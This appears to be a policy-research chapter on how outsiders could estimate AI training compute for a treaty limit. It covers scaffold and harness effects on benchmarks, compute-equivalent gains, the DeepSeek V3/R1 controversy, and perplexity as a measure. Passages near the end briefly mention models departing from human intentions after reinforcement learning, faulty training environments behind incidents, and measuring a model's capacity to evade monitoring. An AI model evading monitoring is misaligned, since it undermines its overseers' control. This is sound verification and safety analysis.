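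News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which the site had also made. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so about 37 of the 92 points between the two scores came from the change of harness. The other 55 still need an explanation, but they don't show that Astra improved equally at everything, since it scored the same as the model it replaced on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

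In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general research tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, another made a written plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's strongest model gained more from a better scaffold on these questions than its weaker models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

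The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

A scaffold can change costs as much as scores. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100. But the same change could help one model and hurt another. Some of the best scaffolds were built for a particular benchmark and may not help much elsewhere.

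Elaborate software around a model doesn't always improve its performance. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It resampled its results many times to see how often each product did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent of the samples. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

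METR suggests that developers built these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's tests run unsupervised. Another likely reason is that METR's own scaffolds already supplied what the models needed. The big improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from restoring the model's memory of its own reasoning, which the Standard harness had removed.

Models can now write scaffolds themselves, but the results are erratic. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had frontier models build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice. They repeated the process 27 times, and scores ranged from zero to near the maximum. Choosing among the versions by their scores on practice games brought the gain on unseen games to 4.5 points. A developer with enough computation could try many scaffolds this way and publish only the best scaffold's result.

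### Why first tests fall short

Evaluators often test a model before anyone knows how to get the best out of it. They may have little time, a generic scaffold or a token limit that suited older models. Elicitation tries to bring the model's measured performance closer to its best, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques ranging from careful prompts to external tools.

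OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an unusually simple case that the company found in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3 percent on the public games. Researchers read its attempts and found two faults in the setup. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

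Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old text raised the score to 38.3 percent and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it offers customers the same two settings through its developer service, and ARC Prize now reports results with and without a company's own memory features.

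Outsiders can also find gains of this kind, so a model can seem to leap forward months after its release without any action by its developer. Poetiq, an independent company, built a scaffold that has a model propose a solution to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, test it and revise it. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task. The method works well on these puzzles because each one comes with solved examples to test solutions against. According to TNW, Nvidia built a scaffold that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

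*Schema* (2026) tested the same models on these games in a basic scaffold, a coding scaffold and a specialised one. It similarly concluded that the models could already understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right scaffold to apply what they knew.

How much capability an ordinary evaluation misses depends on the model and the effort put into elicitation. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. That benchmark has serious faults, but both scores came from the same model on the same test.

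An earlier experiment by METR (2024) found much smaller gains in agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's work after pretraining had raised the agents' success rate by 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further changes to prompts and tools added less, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that a competent developer had left few gains that a modest effort could find. But AISI reports that until late 2025 most models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, while newer ones can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Evaluators who keep their old token limits may now miss more capability than METR did.

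Some evaluators knowingly understate what models can do. In May 2026 AISI explained that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold both lower success rates. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. The low limit is reasonable for comparing models, but a rival government that took the result as a model's maximum ability would underestimate the model. The next model would then look like a larger jump than it was.

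Published research can mislead in the same way. Starace also cites an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. At the time of testing, the median paper's results were 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that gap equals almost nine months of progress.

### Converting gains into training compute

A 28-point gain on one benchmark and a tenfold saving on another are hard to compare with each other, or with a larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain to put such improvements on one scale. For a model trained with compute C, they estimate C′, the training compute that would give the improved score without the new method. The compute-equivalent gain is

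C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses published results rather than new experiments. For many methods, it finds a smaller model with the method that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20×.

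Most of the methods in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. The additional training usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and some methods needed none. Several methods instead used more compute at inference, as these examples from Davidson and colleagues show.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Inference compute |
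|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20× on facts and arithmetic; none in translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a database | over 43× on one set of text; lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | about 9× or more on several tests | none | about 10× |
| A scaffold that searches over possible actions (LATS) | over 10× in programming | none | about 80× |
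| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | over 26× in mathematics | about 0.05% | about 200× |

As with reinforcement learning, additional training that uses little compute compared with the original run can still breach a strict agreement. For a model as large as Grok 4, 1 percent of the original training compute would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50 times the draft treaty's ceiling for further training. A new scaffold or a larger token budget would not breach that ceiling because neither requires training.

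The conversion itself is simple if scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, and a new scaffold adds 7 points. The compute-equivalent gain is

10^(7/10) ≈ 5

An observer who doesn't know about the scaffold would suspect a training run five times as large as the real one. A country that had used half the draft treaty's ceiling would seem to have used two and a half times the ceiling.

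The same 7 points are equivalent to about 2.2× the compute on a test where ten times as much compute adds 20 points, but about 215× on a test where it adds only 3. A very large compute-equivalent gain may therefore be due as much to a task on which bigger models barely help as to a powerful method.

Methods also suit some tasks better than others. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation, whereas a larger training run tends to improve both. A 5× gain from a tool on one benchmark is therefore much less valuable than five times the training compute. For some tasks, the measure can't be applied at all. A model without tools can't run a chemistry experiment however long it was trained, so no value of C′ would let it match a model with tools.

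### Whether the gains add up

If two methods worked independently, their points would add and their compute-equivalent gains would multiply. In the earlier example, two 7-point gains would total 14 points, equivalent to a training run 25 times larger. Davidson and colleagues cite successful combinations but leave open how large the total effect of many methods would be.

As with improvements to training, the combined gain can be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, especially when two methods fix the same weakness. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Part of the difference arises because scores can't exceed 100 percent, and adding the gains from each change measured on its own would have predicted 124 percent. The benefits of the two changes probably also overlap, since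 a model that remembers its earlier reasoning has less to work out again.

Newer models may also have older methods built in. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in more recent models, and today's reasoning models already work step by step. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newest models tended to benefit less from many parallel attempts. A developer in 2026 may therefore no longer get some of the gains measured in 2023.

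Other gains reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth more than 67× on mathematics tests. Training on this text and using majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, were together worth more than 2,000× on two of those tests. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show exactly how much the voting added.

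Better training and larger token budgets also seem to work well together. AISI found that progress over the past year was about 60 percent faster when it gave models 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. One recent model could handle hacking tasks of about 40 minutes at the smaller budget and about 4 hours at the larger one, while the best models could handle about 2 hours and 14 hours. An observer who compared that recent model at the smaller budget with the best models at the larger one would see a 21-fold jump. A factor of 3 would come from the better model and a factor of 7 from letting it run longer.

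## The DeepSeek case: a cheap result read as hidden compute

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reported training R1's base model for less than $6 million, and some prominent people in American AI concluded that the company was hiding chips. No compute limit applied, but this is the clearest real case of people treating a surprisingly good model as evidence of concealed compute, and enough information has since come out to judge their reasoning.

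### The claim and the doubts

R1 started from V3, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

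DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on eleven benchmarks. By Epoch AI's count, o1 did better on six and R1 on five. R1 was slightly ahead on a mathematics competition (79.8 percent against 79.2) and far behind on a test of factual recall (30.1 percent against 47.0). Within a week of R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, accepted that R1 was as good as it looked. He told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because having them violated American export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Other commentators dismissed DeepSeek's results as a propaganda operation.

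*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, made a narrower claim. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, only about 10,000 of them H100s. Another 10,000 or so were H800s, and most of the rest were H20s, which have plenty of memory but much less computing power. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training. Patel and colleagues called R1 a very good model, but they objected to the use of $6 million as the cost of developing V3. They also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its paper to avoid revealing how many chips it had.

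### Checking the V3 run

Epoch AI tested DeepSeek's account of V3 with the six-times formula. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so its training compute was about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The next check was whether the stated chips could have done that much arithmetic in the stated time. DeepSeek trained mostly in 8-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumed that an H800 could perform at most 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second at that precision. The pretraining hours equal about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At peak speed the cluster could have done 1.4 × 10^25 operations in that time, so it needed to run at only about 23 percent of peak. For a faster version of the chip, with a peak of about 2 × 10^15, the figure would be 17 percent.

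Both percentages are low for pretraining, and Epoch AI remarked that the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much. It attributed the cost to traffic between chips. V3's experts were on different chips, so the cluster had to send nearly every token's data back and forth at each layer. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this traffic could have taken more than 11 days over the slower network links, and all of it could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, and by steering each token towards experts on nearby chips.

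The check shows that DeepSeek's account is consistent and physically possible, but not that it is true, because DeepSeek itself reported the number of tokens. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. But if Patel and colleagues were right about the 20,000 H100s and H800s, DeepSeek could have done almost ten times as much training in the same 54 days. The main reason to doubt that it did is that the smaller run is enough to explain how good V3 is.

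Even the reported run was more than three times the draft treaty's ceiling, so an observer would not have needed to look for hidden chips to find a violation.

### Why the result looked impossible

Much of the disbelief came from comparing V3 with Meta's models, because DeepSeek's figures looked far too low if Meta's efficiency was normal. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much training compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took about twelve times as much compute as V3, yet V3 beat it and every other open model in DeepSeek's tests.

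But Meta's models were a poor baseline. They used every parameter on every token, and Llama 3.1 405B was one of the two models that Rohin Shah thought unusually wasteful. V3 has 256 specialised experts in most of its layers but uses only eight of them for each token, plus a shared expert that it always uses. Putting V3's full 671 billion parameters into the six-times formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the real figure.

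DeepSeek also found a way to spread tokens evenly across the experts with less harm to the model. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective when some experts get too many tokens, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affected only which tokens it received, and adjusted that bias up or down after every training step. It also trained V3 to predict tokens beyond the next one, so the model learned more from the same text.

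Other changes saved time or memory rather than FLOP. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication methods shortened the run. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which makes the finished model much cheaper to use. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in storage at about 93 percent. Epoch AI thinks the technique may have improved V3's quality too.

Nobody has measured how much each change contributed to V3's lead over Llama. Epoch AI attributes the lead to algorithmic progress and suspects that better data also helped, but DeepSeek disclosed less about its data than about its design.

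Most of the techniques in V3 were already public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the expert layers to a Google translation model from 2020 and a paper DeepSeek published in January 2024. The compressed attention had appeared in V2, DeepSeek's previous main model, in May 2024. A government that had followed these papers would have found V3 much less surprising.

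The size of the saving also fit the trend. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, judged that V3 and R1 continued a long decline in the cost of a given level of performance, and that the surprise was that this advance came from a Chinese company. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. The published models that people compared with V3 were already behind the private frontier.

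### R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first published R1 without saying how much compute its reinforcement learning had used. Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1-Zero, an earlier experimental version, by multiplying the number of training steps, the answers per step, the average length of an answer and the compute used per token. It read the number of steps and the answer length from charts. For the answers per step, it used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, and it called this assumption the biggest source of uncertainty. Its estimate was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million.

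In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* with the missing numbers. The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, using 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
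|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Length of an answer | about 4,000 tokens on average | at most 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI had warned that its estimate might be too high by a factor of two, but it had assumed about 100 times too many answers. With the disclosed settings and the same average answer length, its formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the result would be about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or somewhat more because long texts take more compute per token. Epoch AI also put R1's reinforcement learning at about 20 percent of pretraining compute. That figure matches its original estimate, so it is probably far too high as well.

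Epoch AI's estimate is six times the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model, but the disclosed settings put R1-Zero below that limit. Epoch AI was sceptical of the accusations against DeepSeek and had no reason to exaggerate. A rival government that made the same reasonable guess about one unpublished setting would have wrongly concluded that the training breached the limit.

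The cost fell by only a factor of five because the chips did little arithmetic per hour. The disclosed hours and settings imply they ran at 1 to 11 percent of peak speed, depending on how long the answers were.

If the disclosure is accurate, DeepSeek did not train R1 on the giant cluster that Patel and colleagues suspected when it left out the compute figure. The run used a quarter as many chips as V3's. But the cost table leaves out failed experiments and preliminary work on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used Nvidia's older A100 chips. Peer reviewers can check whether a paper's numbers make sense, but they don't audit a company's data centre.

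### Final run, total hardware and export law

The public debate conflated the cost of V3's final training run with how many chips DeepSeek had and whether it had obtained them legally. DeepSeek could have reported that cost honestly while owning far more chips than most people realised, including some it had obtained illegally.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the $5.576 million covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the cost of an early R1-type model whose answers DeepSeek used to improve V3 after pretraining. Gregory Allen of CSIS later told Congress that it was not fair to compare this figure with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend on development (Allen, in *Written Testimony*). Headlines that gave $6 million as the price of catching up with OpenAI were wrong, but DeepSeek had not made that claim.

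A large chip fleet would show that DeepSeek could have broken a compute limit, but not that it did. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, almost 300 times the cost of the final run, but developers use their chips for much more than final runs. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a development programme. If that was true of V3, the whole programme took at least 14 million GPU-hours, which would have kept 2,048 chips busy for more than nine months. A company doing that much research while also serving customers needs a much larger fleet.

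Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American export controls of October 2022, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened the rules a year later. The H100 was never legal to sell to China, and CSIS points out that this would have given DeepSeek a motive to lie if it had used any. The analyst Ben Thompson found evidence in V3's design that it hadn't. Much of DeepSeek's engineering went into coping with slow connections between chips, which would have been a strange priority for a company with plenty of H100s. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but the company could still have had H100s elsewhere.

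Whether chips were smuggled or bought legally hardly matters for a compute limit. An H100 and an H800 have the same peak speed, so training V3 on smuggled H100s would not have changed its FLOP count. A company could equally exceed a compute limit with legally bought chips.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could examine DeepSeek's claim because the company had published so much. Anyone could download V3 and confirm its size and structure. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in the model's configuration file and found 653 billion parameters in the selectable experts alone, which fits the stated total. The technical report gave figures for tokens, chips and hours, and a false figure for one would have had to be consistent with the others. According to CSIS, researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, which ruled out the theory that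 DeepSeek had fabricated its methods.

But reproducing a method doesn't show how much compute its inventor used. The published weights don't show how many tokens V3 was trained on, how many earlier runs DeepSeek abandoned, or how much V3 benefited from other companies' models. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data, but it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It later faced more direct accusations of distillation.

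### Later evidence

In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a congressional committee on competition with China, published findings from Nvidia's internal records. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and the records gave the same total of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The records may not be independent confirmation, because the quoted sentence matches one in the summary of DeepSeek's own technical report word for word, and Nvidia's staff may have copied it. Nvidia has also said that it delivered the H800s used for R1 before the export restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

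Hardware traces in V3's weights provide more independent evidence about the chips. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* matched remnants of V3's initial random values to the Hopper generation. The method can't tell an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle Wang's accusation. A separate calculation gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3's run, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported, but it relied on DeepSeek's count of training tokens.

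The same analysis strengthens the case that DeepSeek later used restricted chips. Two versions of V4, released in April 2026, carry the pattern of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which requires an American licence for export to China. Nobody has reported such a licence. The pattern doesn't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, and DeepSeek could have used Blackwell chips to set the models' initial values but other chips to train them. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger version would have needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips if it was trained on them. The suspicion that DeepSeek used undisclosed chips may therefore have been right about V4, but there is still no evidence that it understated the compute it used to train V3.

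## What a model reveals about its training

DeepSeek published V3's weights and a detailed account of the training run. A government accused of breaching a compute limit might publish neither, and its rivals would have to work from the model itself. Most leading models are available only as a service, so outsiders can send questions, read and time the answers, and see the price. Some developers also release the weights, which allow more exact measurements. Neither kind of access shows how many tokens the developer trained on, so anyone estimating training compute has to get that number from another source.

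### Rare facts and model size

A model stores facts in its parameters. Even a small model learns facts that appear thousands of times in its training text, but it has little room for those that appear only a few times, such as the winner of a minor prize in 1994. Extra reasoning rarely recovers a fact that the model never stored. Correct answers to a wide range of obscure factual questions are therefore a sign of a large model.

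OpenAI's o1-mini is a smaller relative of o1, but the difference in size would be hard to infer from their mathematics scores alone. In the results DeepSeek published with R1, o1-mini scored 63.6 percent on a mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2 percent. The gap was much wider on a test of factual recall, where o1-mini scored 7.0 percent and o1 scored 47.0 percent.

Smaller gaps in recall mean much less. R1 scored 30.1 percent on the same test and V3 scored 24.9, although the two have the same number of parameters. GPT-4o scored 38.2, about 9 points below o1, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. The language of the questions matters too, since V3 trailed GPT-4o on English facts but beat it on Chinese ones. Some models also decline to answer when their confidence is low, which lowers the score without removing the knowledge.

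Even a good estimate of a model's size can be a poor guide to its training compute, because recall depends on all of the model's parameters, while training compute depends only on the active ones. Ranking training runs by total model size would put V3 above Llama 3.1 405B, even though Llama took about twelve times as much compute to train.

### Speed and price

Speed and price are better clues to the number of active parameters. To produce a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, which limits how fast a single user can receive an answer:

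maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

A server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes one byte, that limits a model with 37 billion active parameters to about 720 tokens per second, and one with 450 billion to about 60. Real services run slower and spread the cost over many users at once. A developer can also speed up a large model by using more chips, or by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. Price is also an imperfect guide to a model's size, because it includes a profit margin that outsiders have to guess.

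Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) shows how much such guesses matter. He had estimated from prices and likely hardware that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov then lowered his size estimate to about 450 billion active parameters. He now assumed that the chips achieved about 40 percent of their potential when serving customers, instead of 60 to 70 percent, and that Anthropic had used 60 training tokens per active parameter instead of 120.

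These changes have a large effect because an error in size counts twice. If a developer trains on r tokens per active parameter, D equals r × N and the six-times formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × r × N²

Nesov's first set of assumptions gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and his second gives 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. Both are reasonable readings of the same prices. He chose the second set to fit Anthropic's disclosure, so the match doesn't confirm the method.

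Other outsiders seem to have made the same mistake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train its models, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that several models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, but didn't say which ones exceeded it. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably did.

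A very large number of active parameters would still be strong evidence that a developer had breached a low limit. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio associated with Chinchilla scaling, a training run reaches the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with about 91 billion active parameters. A model with 450 billion would take 24 times the ceiling at that ratio. If its developer had trained it from scratch after the agreement, the run could have stayed within the limit only by using far too little text. A small model could also have exceeded the limit. One with 30 billion active parameters passes the ceiling after 5.6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3.

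### Which subjects improved

Reinforcement learning on reasoning helps most where software can check the answer, so the pattern of gains across subjects is a clue to their source. V3 and R1 are a good test because most of the additional work on R1 was training on reasoning. The mathematics score rose from 39.2 to 79.8 percent, while factual recall rose by only about 5 points. A much larger pretraining run would normally have improved both.

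Other causes can produce the same pattern. A developer might have added a lot of worked mathematics to the pretraining text, or trained the model on another model's solutions. Tools such as a calculator also help most with problems that have definite answers. So the pattern is better evidence against a larger pretraining run than for any one alternative. It is weak evidence against a breach, because a country could use its illegal compute for reinforcement learning.

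### The fixed-budget test

Outsiders can check whether a gain came from extra inference compute or scaffolding by giving the old and new models the same tools, number of attempts and token limit. If the new model's lead disappears, the developer probably changed how it ran the model. If the lead remains, the model itself has improved.

The result can depend on the token budget. Reasoning models need long answers to show what they have learned, so a tight limit can hide a gain from training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion by METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models might then score the same with 10,000 tokens but very differently with a million. METR's suggestion is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note, but it is a good reason to repeat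 the comparison at several budgets.

The strictest version allows no written reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that ability under this restriction closely follows how well the underlying model predicts text. An outsider with ordinary access could therefore use this test as a rough measure of pretraining. If a new model is far better at long problems but no better at answering immediately, its gains probably came after pretraining.

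The test is hard to run reliably with ordinary customer access. Many services hide the model's reasoning, and a customer can't be sure that the service makes only one attempt at each answer. Companies also stop offering older models, whose published scores may come from tests run under different conditions. Testers would have to run each new model in a standard setup when it comes out and keep the results for later comparison.

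### Traces of another model

A model that learned from another model's answers may copy its habits as well as its abilities. It may use the same stock phrases, refuse requests in the same words or even give the other model's name as its own. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, especially on obscure questions with many possible wrong answers. If two models independently chose among a hundred equally likely wrong answers, they would agree about once in a hundred times, so agreement on a third of their errors would need an explanation.

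That can happen without deliberate distillation. The web is full of text written by popular models, and the pages V3 trained on included some of it. Two developers may also have trained on the same page with the same error. A tester can partly rule out these causes by looking for agreement that other models trained on similar web text don't share.

Even clear traces of a teacher model don't show how much the student gained from it. They could come from a few thousand examples that changed the student's style, or from a large collection that taught it to reason. If the teacher was a secret model, outsiders would have nothing to compare the student with. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek and two other developers relied mainly on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders would not have had.

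### Perplexity and the weights

With the weights, an observer can count the parameters and measure directly how well the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is the log-perplexity:

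log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Log-perplexity is the loss L in the scaling law from pretraining, and perplexity is its exponential. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 37 percent. At 0.76, that probability is about 47 percent.

The relevant figure is the base model's, measured at the end of pretraining. Later training changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, so a measurement on the finished product can differ for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Most services don't offer the base model or the probability of any token a tester chooses, so an outsider usually needs published base weights or a figure from the developer.

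Comparisons between developers are also unreliable because their models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects this. The models must still be tested on the same text, which has to be new and secret so that developers can't train on it.

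### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's figures for text from its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, while perplexity has remained a useful scale for years and new abilities have appeared as it fell. Under his proposal, developers would agree on perplexity limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

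He acknowledged several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Cornelißen (2026) lists in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. Each company measures it on its own data, it doesn't measure what a model can do, and nobody knows how low it can go. The most important weakness here is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases ability but does not lower perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) records the same statement.

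Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Anyone tracking perplexity alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

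Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic twelve days later and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but the first of his three objections to basing a limit on it was that it misses reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show a larger gap for OpenAI's models.

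| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's test) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss does not reflect every capability gain. This makes loss useful to an observer looking for a hidden run. The jump from GPT-4o to o1, for example, came with no change in loss, so it did not come from a larger pretraining run. The index scores are less exact than they look, because Anthropic's results for different models come from different test settings.

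According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan's second objection was that a developer can easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third was that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

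The two companies agree that perplexity reflects pretraining but misses most of the training that follows. To estimate how much it misses, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to their base models' perplexity and their release dates. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that improvement (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) came without any improvement in perplexity.

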